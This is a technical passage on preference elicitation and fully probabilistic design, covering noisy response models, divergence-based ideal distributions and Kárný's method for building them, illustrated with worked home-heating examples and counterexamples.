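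The response model can also be wrong, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest what effect this has. Their formula has no separate β, which amounts to setting β = 1, and their utilities run from 0 to 1, so the formula implies that a participant comparing the best conceivable option with the worst would choose the best only 73% of the time. Few people are that unreliable about such an easy choice. When predicting answers to future questions, however, the method counts how many sampled utility functions favour each option, as if the participant never made mistakes.

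Wang and colleagues compared their Bayesian method with one that treats each answer as a strict constraint and drops constraints when they conflict. They used eight sets of real options, such as universities and cities, and simulated participants who made between 20 and 80 comparisons. The score was the average share of sampled utility functions that ranked a pair of options in the same order as the true function. When every answer was correct, the strict method scored higher on seven of the eight sets, though usually by less than 0.01. The Bayesian method may have scored lower because it allowed for mistakes that weren't there. When 30% of the answers were wrong, the Bayesian method scored higher on all eight sets, with the largest difference being 0.856 to 0.799.

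The wrong answers in this test were always about the pairs with the smallest differences in utility, the pattern the logit model describes. The format effects that Hershey and Schoemaker found instead shift many answers in the same direction. A response model can include this shift only if its builder knows roughly how large it is.

Boutilier also assumes that the utility function stays the same during the interview, as do Wang and colleagues. Despite their paper's title, Wang and colleagues model the participant as consulting existing preferences, and leave preferences that change to future work. Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues argue in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* that each additional question provides information but also leads the respondent to adapt to the task and decide in ways specialised for it.

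For example, after ten comparisons of comfort with savings, the householder may start looking only at the savings figure because this is quicker. Their answers would become more consistent and the system more confident about w, even though the householder still cares about a warm bedroom. The usual calculation of expected value ignores this effect, so it overestimates the value of late questions. If Li and colleagues are right, a short interview can predict behaviour better than a long one.

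### Counting wrong answers

In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) deal with wrong answers without a prior or a specified error rate. Their system scores each option by a weighted average of its attributes. It draws several thousand sets of weights at random and, for each set, counts how many of the participant's answers would be mistakes if those weights were the true ones. It keeps every set whose count is within two of the lowest. When the same option scores highest under every remaining set, the system recommends that option.

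In the heating example, the system would ask "A or B?" until the user had chosen one plan three more times than the other. If 10% of answers are wrong and mistakes are independent, this takes an average of 3.7 questions, and the system chooses the wrong plan about once in 730 interviews. If 25% are wrong, it takes an average of 5.6 questions, and the risk rises to one in 28.

The method is closer to Bayes' rule than its description suggests. With a fixed error rate of 10%, each additional mistake makes the observed answers nine times less probable, so keeping every set of weights within two mistakes of the best means keeping those that make the answers at least 1/81 as probable as the best set does. The ranking of the sets is the same for any fixed error rate below 50%, so the method doesn't need the rate as an input. The sampling also acts partly as a prior. The faster version of the method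 chooses its next question by counting how many of the remaining sets favour each option, so options that are best over a large range of weights have more influence on the choice.

Escamocher and colleagues compared two versions of their method with minimax regret and with a Bayesian method by Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier. (Viappiani also co-wrote the comparison.) The Bayesian method doesn't plan ahead. As a shortcut, it looks for the pair of options from which the participant's favourite would have the highest expected utility. For A and B, that expected utility is 0.621, as before. If answers are error-free, a question is worth at least as much as this figure implies, because the system can always recommend the option that the participant picks.

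The tests used 1,000 options, and the simulated participants gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The first number in each cell of the table is for three attributes and the second is for six.

| Method | Questions | Seconds per question | Best option found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 5 and 17 | 4.1 and 3.7 | 60% and 28% |
| Bayesian | 12 and 36 | 2.6 and 5.5 | 97% and 100% |
| Counting mistakes, fast version | 11 and 36 | 0.04 and 0.04 | 100% and 100% |
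| Counting mistakes, even split | 12 and 28 | 0.3 and 4.8 | 100% and 100% |

The faster version asks about the options that score best under the most remaining weight sets. The other version looks for a question that divides the remaining sets as evenly as possible, which takes longer but needs fewer questions when there are many attributes. Minimax regret stops early and often picks the wrong option because it treats every answer as correct.

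The last column exaggerates the harm done by some errors. Among 1,000 options, the second best may be almost as good as the best, but recommending it still counts as a failure. The Bayesian method stops when the expected loss falls below 0.001, so its few failures may have done the participant very little harm. The clearest advantage of counting mistakes is speed. Its fast version was about as accurate as the Bayesian method and took a small fraction of the time.

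In tests with four attributes, the fast version found the best option every time when up to 15% of answers were wrong, 94% of the time at 20%, and 88% at 25%. Requiring a larger lead makes it more reliable but lengthens the interview. Escamocher and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong recommendation approaches zero as the required lead grows. Their proof assumes that one of the sampled sets of weights answers every question as the participant's true weights would, and that the probability of a mistake always stays below some limit under 50%.

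Format effects can push the probability of an error above that limit, because they may lead most people with the householder's preferences to choose the worse plan. It is also doubtful that mistakes are independent, because someone who hears the same question four times will probably remember their earlier answers. The proof still holds if an error becomes more likely each time the participant makes it, but only if its probability stays below the limit. The simulated participants had no such biases or memories, so the 100% success rates are weak evidence of how well the method would work with real people.

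### Answers in ordinary language

The systems described so far accept only a choice between predefined options. Wang and colleagues suggest adding written feedback, which could reveal preferences that no fixed question covers. A householder might write, "I hate getting up in the cold, though I do watch the bills, and it has to be warm when my mother stays." A *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret writing, could turn such a reply into evidence about w. It could also phrase the question with the highest expected value as a readable sentence.

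The system still needs a response model to interpret the reply. Suppose it considers weights of 0.45 and 0.65 equally likely before reading the reply. The language model has to estimate how much more likely someone with the higher weight is to make the remark about cold mornings than someone with the lower weight. If it estimates 1.1 times as likely, the average of w becomes 0.555 and plan B stays ahead. If it estimates 1.2 times, the average becomes 0.559 and the system switches to plan A.

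One such switch matters little because the two plans are almost equally good at those averages. But errors multiply over a conversation. If five separate remarks each favour the higher weight by 1.2 to 1, together they favour it by about 2.5 to 1. If a language model rated each at 3 to 1, the combined odds would be 243 to 1, and the system would stop asking questions long before it had good reason to.

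The remark about the householder's mother raises a different problem, because the utility function has no attribute for guests. Free text revealed a preference that a fixed list of questions would have missed, but to use it, the system has to add that attribute and ask how guests change the value of warmth. If the system instead fits the remark into the existing model, it will conclude that the householder wants a warmer bedroom every night.

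The wording of a question is also a risk, because "Would you pay more for a warmer room?" and "Would you accept a colder room to save money?" can describe the same two plans but get different answers. To reduce both risks, the system can use the written reply to decide what to ask about, show the householder the two plans with their temperatures and costs, and update w only on the choice they make.

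## How can preferences be written as a probability distribution?

Every method described so far produces a utility function, or a set or distribution of them. Fully probabilistic design instead expresses the participant's wishes as a probability distribution, the same form as the environment model. This ideal distribution, I(a,d), gives wanted behaviour a high probability, and the system looks for the strategy that brings real behaviour as close to it as possible. Kárný and Guy (2006), in *Fully probabilistic control design*, describe the design of any controller under uncertainty as an attempt to bring behaviour close to what someone desires, and their method expresses both the actual and the desired behaviour as probabilities.

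### How far a setting is from the ideal

Suppose the householder cares only whether the bedroom is comfortable at seven. If the boiler starts early, the room is comfortable on 80% of mornings, and if it starts late, on 50%. The ideal gives comfort a probability of 0.9 under either setting. (The heating calculations are again illustrations.)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is

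D(p||q) = Σ p(x) · ln[p(x)/q(x)], summed over all values x.

For the early start, this is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044. For the late start it is 0.511, so the early start is much closer to the ideal.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Swapping p and q changes the result, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. The divergence of the late start from the ideal is 0.511, but the divergence of the ideal from the late start is 0.368. For the first distribution, Kárný uses the one that makes full use of what is known, which here is the model of what will happen.

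The definition in *A Bayesian characterization of relative entropy* (Baez and Fritz, 2014) includes the standard rule that the divergence is infinite if q gives zero probability to something that has positive probability under p. Giving a result probability zero in the ideal therefore forbids it, but this only works if some strategy is certain to avoid that result.

### The closest strategy

Together, the environment model M and the strategy S give each combination of attributes a and decision d the probability M(a|d)S(d). Garrabé and Russo (2022), in *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control*, call such a joint distribution the most general description of the closed loop from an outside observer's viewpoint. Fully probabilistic design chooses the S that minimises D(MS||I).

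Like the closed loop, the ideal splits into two factors, I(a|d) for the results and I(d) for the decisions. The logarithm turns the products into sums, so

D(MS||I) = Σ S(d) · {ln[S(d)/I(d)] + ω(d)}, summed over all decisions d,

where ω(d) is the divergence of M(a|d) from I(a|d), as calculated above for the two settings. Now let n be the sum of I(d) · exp[−ω(d)] over all decisions, and define

S\*(d) = I(d) · exp[−ω(d)] / n.

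Substituting this into the previous formula gives D(MS||I) = D(S||S\*) − ln n. The term ln n doesn't depend on the strategy, and D(S||S\*) is smallest when S equals S\*. The best strategy is therefore S\*, which leaves a divergence of −ln n.

If the ideal gives each setting a probability of 0.5, the early start's probability is multiplied by exp(−0.044) = 0.957 and the late start's by exp(−0.511) = 0.600. After rescaling, the controller starts the boiler early with probability 0.61 and late with probability 0.39, which leaves a divergence of 0.25. Always starting early would leave a divergence of 0.74, because the ideal includes both settings. But it would make the bedroom comfortable on 80% of mornings, compared with 68% under the optimal strategy.

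### Planning over several evenings

Tonight's setting can affect tomorrow, for example by leaving the walls cold. The system then needs a state s, which contains everything relevant at the start of an evening, and a value v(s), the smallest divergence it can still achieve from there. After the last evening, v is zero. For each earlier evening, the system calculates

ω(d,s) = Σ M(s′|d,s) · {ln[M(s′|d,s)/I(s′|d,s)] + v(s′)}, summed over the possible next states s′,

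v(s) = −ln Σ I(d|s) · exp[−ω(d,s)], summed over all decisions d.

It works backwards from the last evening to the first, and the best strategy in each state is proportional to I(d|s) · exp[−ω(d,s)]. Zugarová and Guy (2020), in *Similarity-based transfer learning of decision policies*, write ω as two terms, one for the divergence on the current step and one for the future. Suppose the future term is 0.25 after a comfortable night and 0.80 after a cold one. The early start now has a second advantage, which raises its probability from 0.61 to 0.65.

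Planning with utilities also works backwards, but it has to search for the best decision in each state. When preferences are written as a probability distribution, a formula gives the strategy directly. Its sums still cover every state, so they can be very long in a detailed model.

### Expected utility as a limiting case

A system that already has a utility function can turn it into an ideal distribution:

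I(a,d) = M(a|d) · q(d) · exp[u(a,d)/λ] / Z.

Here q(d) is a starting distribution over decisions, λ is a positive number, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The environment model appears in both the closed loop and the ideal, so it cancels in the divergence:

D(MS||I) = D(S||q) − (expected utility of S)/λ + ln Z.

The system now trades off expected utility against closeness to q. The best strategy chooses each decision d with probability proportional to q(d) · exp[EU(d)/λ]. If q is uniform, this is the logit formula from the response models, with β = 1/λ. As λ shrinks, expected utility increasingly outweighs closeness to q.

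For one of the two householders in the original heating example, economy had an expected utility of 0.7 and steady heating had 0.6. With equal starting probabilities, the controller chooses economy 52% of the time at λ = 1, 73% at λ = 0.1 and more than 99.99% at λ = 0.01.

Kárný and Molnárová prove a general version of this result and say that fully probabilistic design "strictly and densely" extends standard decision making with utilities. "Densely" means that for every standard problem and every tolerance, some ideal distribution leads to a strategy whose expected utility is within that tolerance of the best. In their proof, the shortfall is at most λ times the divergence of the best ordinary strategy from the starting distribution. With two settings and equal starting probabilities, this bound is λ · ln 2, or about 0.007 at λ = 0.01. "Strictly" means that some ideals have no standard equivalent,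 because a standard problem with a single best decision never requires a randomised strategy.

The bound requires this divergence to be finite. If the dial were continuous instead of having two settings, a strategy that always picks one exact position would have infinite divergence from any smooth starting distribution. The argument would then have to use a strategy concentrated near the best position instead.

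Kárný and Molnárová also warn against rescaling M(a|d) · exp[u(a,d)] separately for each decision. Steady heating always leads to the same result, so its rescaled ideal puts all the probability on that result, and its divergence is zero however much the householder dislikes the result. Economy's divergence is 0.09, so a controller that compared only these divergences would choose steady heating even for the householder who is better off with economy.

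The theorem shows that ideal distributions can express the same preferences as utility functions. It doesn't make elicitation easier, because building this ideal requires knowing u. The ideal also contains the environment model, so when the controller detects that the house is draughty, it has to recalculate the ideal even though the householder's preferences haven't changed. A system designed to keep beliefs and preferences apart, as Savage did, still has to store u separately.

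### The case for this particular divergence

Many other measures compare two distributions, so the choice of Kullback-Leibler divergence needs a justification. Kárný (2008), in *Bayesian Paradigm and Fully Probabilistic Design*, argues that existing axioms, including Savage's, do not suit closed loops, where decisions influence what happens next. He starts from an ordering of strategies, represents it by an integral over possible behaviours, and adds conditions on the function inside the integral. He calls this an "engineering attempt" and leaves some technical assumptions implicit. Kárný and Kroupa (2012), in *Axiomatisation of fully probabilistic design*, seek firmer foundations for the method, whose motivation had been mostly heuristic. They conclude that the method properly extends standard Bayesian decision making.

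According to Kárný and Molnárová, the axioms select Kullback-Leibler divergence from a broad family of measures because it doesn't create an unjustified link between unrelated problems. If one system handles both the heating and the grocery orders, and neither affects the other, the best heating strategy shouldn't depend on the groceries. Kullback-Leibler divergence meets this condition because the divergences of the two problems add up. Kárný and Molnárová accept that other divergences are possible when the problem is formulated in a way that rules out such combinations.

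Kungurtsev and Russo (2026), in *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design*, replace it with *Tsallis divergence*,

D_r(p||q) = {Σ p(x) · [p(x)/q(x)]^(r−1) − 1} / (r − 1).

As r approaches 1, this becomes Kullback-Leibler divergence. Other values of r change how much weight the measure gives to unlikely events, which Kungurtsev and Russo consider useful for data with extreme values, such as those from financial markets. The price is that divergences no longer add up. For two unrelated problems with divergences D₁ and D₂, the definition gives a total of D₁ + D₂ + (r − 1) · D₁ · D₂. (The paper prints the last term with the opposite sign.)

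The usual derivation of the backward calculation relies on addition, so Kungurtsev and Russo use repeated passes instead. Each pass works backwards through all the steps while holding some terms at their values from the previous pass, then mixes the new strategy with the old one. They have withdrawn an earlier claim that this procedure converges to the best strategy, though the claim still appears elsewhere in the paper. They also leave open whether a best strategy exists.

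With a finite number of states and decisions, there seems to be a simpler way. The sum in the definition contains one factor for each step, so the system can still work backwards by multiplying where it used to add. For a single evening with r = 2, this gives the early start a probability of 0.71. With r = 0.5, it gives 0.55. The same factors let the system optimise heating and groceries separately, so the condition about unrelated problems, as Kárný and Molnárová summarise it, doesn't seem sufficient to exclude Tsallis divergence. (This analysis follows from the definition and is not taken from either paper.)

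### One language for beliefs and wishes

Kárný expects several practical benefits from writing preferences as probabilities. Every participant's preferences take the same standard form. Existing tools for combining probabilistic knowledge can merge different people's preferences, even if they conflict or cover different attributes. Where nobody has expressed a preference, a general rule can fill the gap.

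The system fills gaps using the *minimum Kullback-Leibler divergence principle*. It starts with a rough guess at the distribution and changes it only as much as the participant's statements require. Suppose the guess gives probability 0.35 to a comfortable night with low energy use, 0.50 to a comfortable night with high use, and 0.15 to a cold night with low use. The householder asks for comfort with probability 0.9 and doesn't mention energy. The rule keeps the ratio between the two comfortable results, so the completed ideal distribution is 0.37, 0.53 and 0.10.

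This ideal is complete, but because of the guess it now favours high energy use on more than half of all nights, which the householder never asked for. The next step in elicitation is to choose that guess well, and Kárný's method for building an ideal from a list of desired values depends on it.

Merging raises a similar problem. If one flatmate's ideal gives comfort a probability of 0.9 and the other's gives 0.6, the system could look for the distribution with the smallest average divergence from theirs, which gives 0.79. Measuring the divergences in the opposite direction, from the merged distribution to theirs, gives 0.75. A shared scale also doesn't show how much each flatmate cares, so their utilities remain difficult to compare.

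### Stating an ideal probability

A full ideal distribution needs at least as many numbers as a utility function. For the 105 combinations of states and actions in the simulated environment described earlier, the distribution has 104 free probabilities and the utility function has 103 free utilities. Kárný says that a partial description of preferences is "much easier" to give than the ideal distribution.

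The individual numbers can also be hard to interpret. A utility at least corresponds to a lottery that the householder can consider. The obvious question about an ideal probability is how often the bedroom should be comfortable, and the obvious answer is "always". But an ideal of 1 makes the divergence infinite for both settings, and the method can't choose between them. The householder has to name something less than 1, and the exact figure matters:

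| Ideal probability of comfort | Early starts | Comfortable mornings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 77% | 73% |
| 0.999 | 87% | 76% |

A householder may see little difference between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, but the controller treats 0.999 as a noticeably stronger preference. Prospect theory gives some reason to doubt that people can make such distinctions reliably.

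The first row shows a different problem. Someone who says 0.6 probably means that the room should be comfortable on at least 60% of mornings. The method treats 0.6 as a target and penalises results above it as well as below. The late start, at 50%, is closer to the target than the early start, at 80%, so the controller chooses the worse setting slightly more often. The general framework in Garrabé and Russo avoids this by allowing a separate constraint that sets a minimum probability for a desired set of states.

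Probabilities are more natural when the participant has a target and a tolerance. An engineer who wants a room at 19 degrees, give or take one degree, can write this as a bell curve with a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of one, without answering any lottery questions. Using this curve also assumes that an error of two degrees is four times as bad as an error of one, which the engineer may want to check.

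### Whether randomising is wanted

The controller starts the boiler late on 39% of evenings because the ideal gave each setting a probability of 0.5. The householder probably doesn't mind which setting runs as long as the bedroom is warm, but a probability of 0.5 for each literally means wanting both used equally often.

For this case, Kárný and Molnárová offer the option of setting the ideal decision rule equal to whatever strategy the system chooses. The term ln[S(d)/I(d)] then disappears, and the system always picks the decision with the smallest ω(d), which here is the early start. A builder who wants to express no preference between the settings should therefore leave this part of the ideal open instead of entering equal probabilities.

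An intermediate solution is to weight the two kinds of departure from the ideal differently, though the builder must then also choose the relative weight. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, give separate weights to the divergences of the strategy and of the environment's behaviour, and recover classical control problems as special cases. If departures in comfort count five times as much as departures in the use of the settings, the controller starts early on 91% of evenings.

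In a study by Halevy and colleagues, some people preferred to leave choices to chance when betting on shapes that were hard to tell apart. This is weak evidence that a householder would want a randomly chosen setting that makes the morning cold when a better setting is available.

Randomising also keeps the controller learning about both settings, but the probability stays at 0.39 whether the 50% estimate for the late start is based on ten nights of data or ten thousand. The controller would therefore keep experimenting long after there was nothing left to learn. To balance learning against comfort properly, Kárný and Molnárová include the accumulated data in the state, because today's decision affects what data the system will have tomorrow. This makes the backward calculation much larger. Zugarová and Guy use a method that needs less computation, for a strategy learnt from past data. When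 recent behaviour has matched the ideal poorly, their system occasionally picks a decision completely at random. Otherwise it follows the learnt strategy.

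## How does a list of desired values become a full distribution?

In Kárný's method for building an ideal distribution, the participant names a *desired set* αᵢ for each attribute i. A householder might name "comfortable" for the bedroom and "low" for energy use. Naming a set only means that the values in it are better than the values outside it. The householder can easily say that comfortable is better than cold, but may not know whether the ideal probability of a comfortable bedroom is 0.99 or 0.999. Kárný asks about one attribute at a time because people can rarely do more than compare things in pairs. Participants may also give each attribute a weight, but he thinks few are able to.

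The system turns the desired sets into numbers in three steps:

1. It picks a reference decision, written d̄, that makes the desired values likely.
2. It copies the *marginal distribution* of each attribute, which is the probability of each of its values regardless of the other attributes, from the environment model for that decision: I(aᵢ) = M(aᵢ|d̄).
3. It completes these marginals to a joint distribution I(a,d) over all attributes and decisions.

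The householder never has to name a probability, because the system takes every marginal from what a real decision can achieve. (The heating examples in this section, and all calculations that go beyond Kárný's own tables, are illustrations.)

### Choosing the reference decision

Kárný originally used a separate best decision for each attribute. This suits wishes stated one attribute at a time, and it makes attributes easy to add or drop. It also needs only the marginals of the environment model, which are more reliable than the full model because learning how attributes depend on each other takes a lot of data. He and Guy used this approach in a paper for *The 2nd International Workshop on Decision Making with Multiple Imperfect Decision Makers* (Institute of Information Theory and Automation, 2011).

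The drawback is that different attributes may need different decisions. In the original heating example, steady heating is best for comfort and the economy setting is best for low energy use. Choosing separately for each attribute gives an ideal in which the room is always comfortable and energy use is always low. No setting achieves both, and neither does any random mixture of the two settings. Kárný dropped the approach for this reason.

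An obvious alternative is to pick the single decision that makes it most likely that all the attributes have desired values at once. Kárný shows with an invented example how this can go wrong. Here are his numbers, with labels from the earlier example of a householder who wants a warm bathroom and hot water in the morning:

| Setting | Both ready | Bathroom only | Water only | Neither | Bathroom ready in total | Water ready in total |
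|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Setting 1 is more likely to have both the bathroom and the water ready, with a probability of 0.40 against 0.30 for Setting 2. But if the system copies Setting 1's marginals, the bathroom and the water will each be cold on 55% of mornings in the ideal distribution, which contradicts the householder's stated wishes. Setting 2 makes each of them ready on 60% of mornings.

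Kárný therefore adopts a rule that looks at the attributes separately but chooses one decision for all of them. The reference decision d̄ is the one that maximises

Σ wᵢ · Pr(aᵢ is in αᵢ | d), summed over all attributes i,

where the weights wᵢ are positive and sum to one. With equal weights, setting 1 scores 0.45 and setting 2 scores 0.60, so the rule picks setting 2.

He argues for the rule on the grounds that its choice, d̄, is *Pareto-optimal*, which means that no other decision can make one desired set more likely without making another less likely. If some decision gave every desired set at least the probability that d̄ gives it, and gave one of them more, its weighted sum would be larger than that of d̄. This is impossible because d̄ has the largest sum. Setting 1 is not Pareto-optimal because setting 2 is better for both attributes.

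Pareto optimality is a weak recommendation, though, since many decisions may have it. A weighted sum can't select all of them. Suppose one setting has the bathroom ready with probability 0.9 and the water with 0.1, another has these reversed, and a compromise gives each 0.45. The compromise is Pareto optimal because each extreme is worse on one attribute. But for any weights that sum to 1, the compromise scores 0.45 and one of the extremes scores at least 0.5, so a weighted sum never selects the compromise.

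The rule can also produce the fault that Kárný found in the joint choice, an ideal that gives an unwanted value a higher probability than the desired one. In the environment from his own simulation, with equal weights, the rule selects a decision that gives the first attribute its desired value 45% of the time, although the other available decision achieves 60%. It does so because the second attribute gains more than the first loses, which makes the sum higher.

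If the participant supplies no weights, the system can make them equal. Kárný expects better results from choosing the weights whose reference decision has the highest probability of satisfying every wish at once. This uses the joint probability again, but only to choose among decisions that are best under some set of weights. In the table, setting 2 is best under every set of weights, so this method still cannot choose setting 1.

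Weights chosen this way also don't measure importance. With a weight of w on comfort and 1 − w on low energy use, economy scores 1 − 0.3w and steady heating scores w, so economy scores higher if w is below about 0.77. Economy satisfies both wishes on 70% of nights and steady heating never does, so the system will choose a weight below 0.77 and use economy as its reference. The householder who dreaded a cold bedroom, and would have been better off with steady heating, has to supply a weight above 0.77 to prevent this.

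The rule already selects a decision, so the system could apply it every evening, but would then stop learning about the other settings. d̄ also accounts for only one step ahead, which can make the closed loop unstable when decisions have later effects. Kárný therefore uses d̄ only to set the marginals of the ideal.

### Completing the distribution

Marginals leave a lot open. If the bathroom and the water are each ready with probability 0.6, the probability that both are ready could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. Kárný fills the gap with the minimum Kullback-Leibler divergence principle. His starting guess is

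P(a,d) = M(a|d) · s(d),

where s(d) is a model of the optimal strategy that the system learns from observed decisions. Among all distributions with the required marginals, he takes the one for which D(I||P) is smallest.

The divergence splits into two parts. One compares the attributes under I and P, and the other compares the decisions that accompany each attribute value. The participant's wishes constrain only the attributes, so the system can make the part for decisions zero by setting I(d|a) = P(d|a). Minimising the rest gives

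I(a,d) = P(a,d) · Π Λᵢ(aᵢ) / J.

Each *multiplier* Λᵢ(aᵢ) is a positive number that raises or lowers the probability of one value of one attribute, and J makes the probabilities sum to one. With five attributes of ten levels each, 50 multipliers are enough to turn P into the ideal, although the calculation must still sum over 100,000 combinations.

Suppose the learnt strategy uses the two settings in the table equally often. The completion then looks like this:

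| Distribution | Both ready | Bathroom only | Water only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess P | 0.350 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.300 |
| Completed ideal | 0.430 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.230 |
| Product of the marginals | 0.360 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.160 |

The last row shows the result of multiplying the marginals together, as the 2011 workshop paper did. That paper presents the product as the distribution with the smallest divergence from P, which is true only when P is a product of separate factors, one for each attribute. Here the product's divergence from P is 0.061, compared with 0.018 for the completed ideal. The 2013 chapter uses the correct formula, which preserves the tendency of the bathroom and the water to be ready on the same mornings.

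No strategy produces the completed ideal. It gives "both ready" a probability of 0.43, but neither setting achieves more than 0.40. Always using setting 2 is the only way to get both marginals up to 0.6, and then both are ready only 30% of the time. Kárný calls his ideals reachable, but this holds only for each attribute separately. Fully probabilistic design doesn't need a reachable ideal, so this does little harm by itself. But it weakens his argument against choosing the best decision for each attribute separately, which was that nothing could attain the result.

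### Finding the multipliers

The multipliers usually have no formula, so the system has to find them by repeated correction. It can do this with *iterative proportional fitting*, a method statisticians have long used to adjust a table of counts to known totals. The method corrects one attribute at a time by multiplying each probability by the ratio of the required marginal to the current one.

In the example, the bathroom is warm with probability 0.525 under P. The system multiplies the probabilities of results with a warm bathroom by 0.6/0.525 and the others by 0.4/0.475, which brings the bathroom's probability to 0.6 and the water's to 0.547. Correcting the water's probability in the same way moves the bathroom's to 0.615, which is slightly too high. After a second round of both corrections, the bathroom's probability is 0.601 and the water's is 0.6.

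Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, proved that this procedure always reaches the distribution with the smallest divergence if the number of possible results is finite and some distribution meets all the constraints without using results that the starting guess rules out. The key step is an analogue of Pythagoras' theorem. If Q is the closest distribution to R that meets one of the constraints, and T is any distribution that meets them all, then

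D(T||R) = D(T||Q) + D(Q||R).

Each correction therefore brings the system's distribution closer to every distribution that meets all the constraints, including the solution. Kárný's problem satisfies Csiszár's conditions when the attributes and decisions take finitely many values, because Kárný assumes every combination has positive probability.

Csiszár's proof doesn't cover continuous attributes such as an exact temperature. *An Optimal Transport approach for the Schrödinger bridge problem* (2019) proves convergence for several attributes on much more general spaces, under a boundedness condition. Eckstein and Lakhal show in *Exponential convergence of general iterative proportional fitting procedures* (2025) that the remaining error in the divergence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They assume that the logarithms of the densities stay within fixed limits and that the constraints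 meet a geometric condition.

These results all concern corrections made one after another, whereas Kárný's procedure recalculates all the multipliers at once from their values in the previous round. He conjectures that the procedure converges and says that numerical experiments strongly support this.

The conjecture is correct when there are two attributes, as in the simulation Kárný reports. Each new multiplier for the bathroom depends only on the previous multiplier for the water, and vice versa. The procedure therefore amounts to two alternating runs of proportional fitting, and Csiszár's theorem applies to both.

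With three attributes, the procedure can fail. Suppose one boiler serves the bedroom, the bathroom and the hot water, so on 90% of mornings either all three are ready or none is. Under one setting, all three are ready with probability 0.55 and none with probability 0.35. Under the other, these two probabilities are swapped. Under both, the six mixed results are equally likely and have a total probability of 0.10. If the learnt strategy uses the settings equally often, each attribute starts with a 0.5 probability of being ready and has a target of 0.6.

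Correcting only the bedroom already brings the bathroom and the water to 0.587, because they are usually ready together. Kárný's procedure makes the full correction three times in the same round and overshoots to 0.75. In the next round it overcorrects to 0.31, then to 0.92. It ends up alternating between an ideal in which each attribute is ready 99.9% of the time and one in which each is ready 0.3% of the time. (This counterexample follows from applying Kárný's formula and isn't in the chapter.)

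The simplest remedy is to correct one attribute at a time. *Iterative proportional scaling revisited* (2016) explains that no step can make the overall fit worse, because each correction is the best possible change to one part of the solution while the rest stays fixed. If the system has to correct all the attributes at once, it can make smaller corrections. Csiszár describes one such method, *generalised iterative scaling*, in *Iterative Algorithms with an Information Geometry Background*. John Darroch and Douglas Ratcliff introduced it in 1972. It multiplies each probability by the geometric mean of the correction ratios, which is the square root of their product for two attributes and the cube root for three. It provably converges under the same conditions as the one-at-a-time procedure.

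### The additive rule inside the method

Kárný criticises the assumption of additive independence. Yet his rule for picking d̄ maximises the expected value of an additive utility function:

u(a) = Σ wᵢ · hᵢ(aᵢ), where hᵢ(aᵢ) is 1 if aᵢ is in αᵢ and 0 otherwise.

The average of hᵢ is the probability that attribute i has a desired value, so the expected value of u is the weighted sum in the rule. With equal weights, u is 1 when both the bathroom and the water are ready, 0.5 when only one is, and 0 when neither is.

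A householder who wants a proper shower or nothing gets no value from a warm bathroom without hot water. Their expected utility is 0.40 for setting 1 and 0.30 for setting 2, so setting 1 is better for them, but the rule rejects it. More generally, let v be the value of having only one of the two ready. The expected utilities are then 0.4 + 0.1v and 0.3 + 0.6v, and setting 1 is better if v is below 0.2. The householder described earlier had a v of 0.3, so the rule's choice happens to be right for them, although their preferences aren't additive. All these people have the same desired sets, so the system can't distinguish between them.

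Completing the distribution might seem to correct this, since it restores the dependence between attributes. But that dependence comes from the environment model and the learnt strategy. It reflects how often the bathroom and the water are ready together, which is a different matter from how much the householder wants them together. The completed ideal can be written as

I(a,d) = M(a|d) · s(d) · exp[Σ ln Λᵢ(aᵢ)] / J.

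This has the same form as the ideal that represents a utility function in fully probabilistic design, with s as the starting distribution, λ = 1 and Σ ln Λᵢ(aᵢ) as the utility function. That utility function is additive, whatever the environment looks like. As before, the best strategy chooses each decision d with probability proportional to s(d) · exp[EU(d)]. In the shower example, having the bathroom or the water ready is worth 0.236 each. Setting 1 has an average of 0.9 of them ready and setting 2 has 1.2, so the controller chooses setting 2 on 52% of mornings. The householder who wants a proper shower or nothing would want it to lean the other way. (This result follows from Kárný's formula, but he doesn't draw it himself.)

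So Kárný's method still assumes additive independence. An algorithm calculates multipliers to replace the weights an analyst would elicit, which saves the participant a lot of work but makes the assumption harder to notice. As with other additive models, the system can sometimes avoid the problem by merging the two attributes into one. If the desired value is then "shower possible", the rule compares 0.40 with 0.30 and picks setting 1. To find out whether to merge the attributes, the system can ask the householder to choose between the two rows of the original table.

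### Copying the failures of the reference decision

A desired set divides the values of an attribute into good and bad without ranking the bad ones. The ideal still needs a probability for each bad value, and Kárný takes these probabilities from the reference decision as well. Suppose the householder wants the bedroom to be comfortable, but it could also end up cool or freezing. The householder can heat it quickly, which usually works but sometimes makes the boiler cut out, heat it gently, which is safer, or leave the heating off.

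| Setting | Comfortable | Cool | Freezing | Learnt strategy s | Best strategy for the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 49% | 56% |
| Gentle | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 49% | 41% |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2% | 3% |

(Kárný's assumptions rule out exact zeros, but very small numbers in their place would give the same result.)

Quick heating is the reference decision because it has the best chance of a comfortable room. When it fails, the room is usually freezing, so the ideal gives "freezing" a probability of 0.15 and "cool" 0.05. The starting guess was 0.10 for freezing and 0.16 for cool. The multipliers are 1.09 for comfortable, 0.31 for cool and 1.45 for freezing. If they are used as a utility function, a freezing bedroom scores higher than a comfortable one. The controller therefore raises the probability of "off" from 2.0% to 3.1%, although that setting never gives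 the householder what they asked for.

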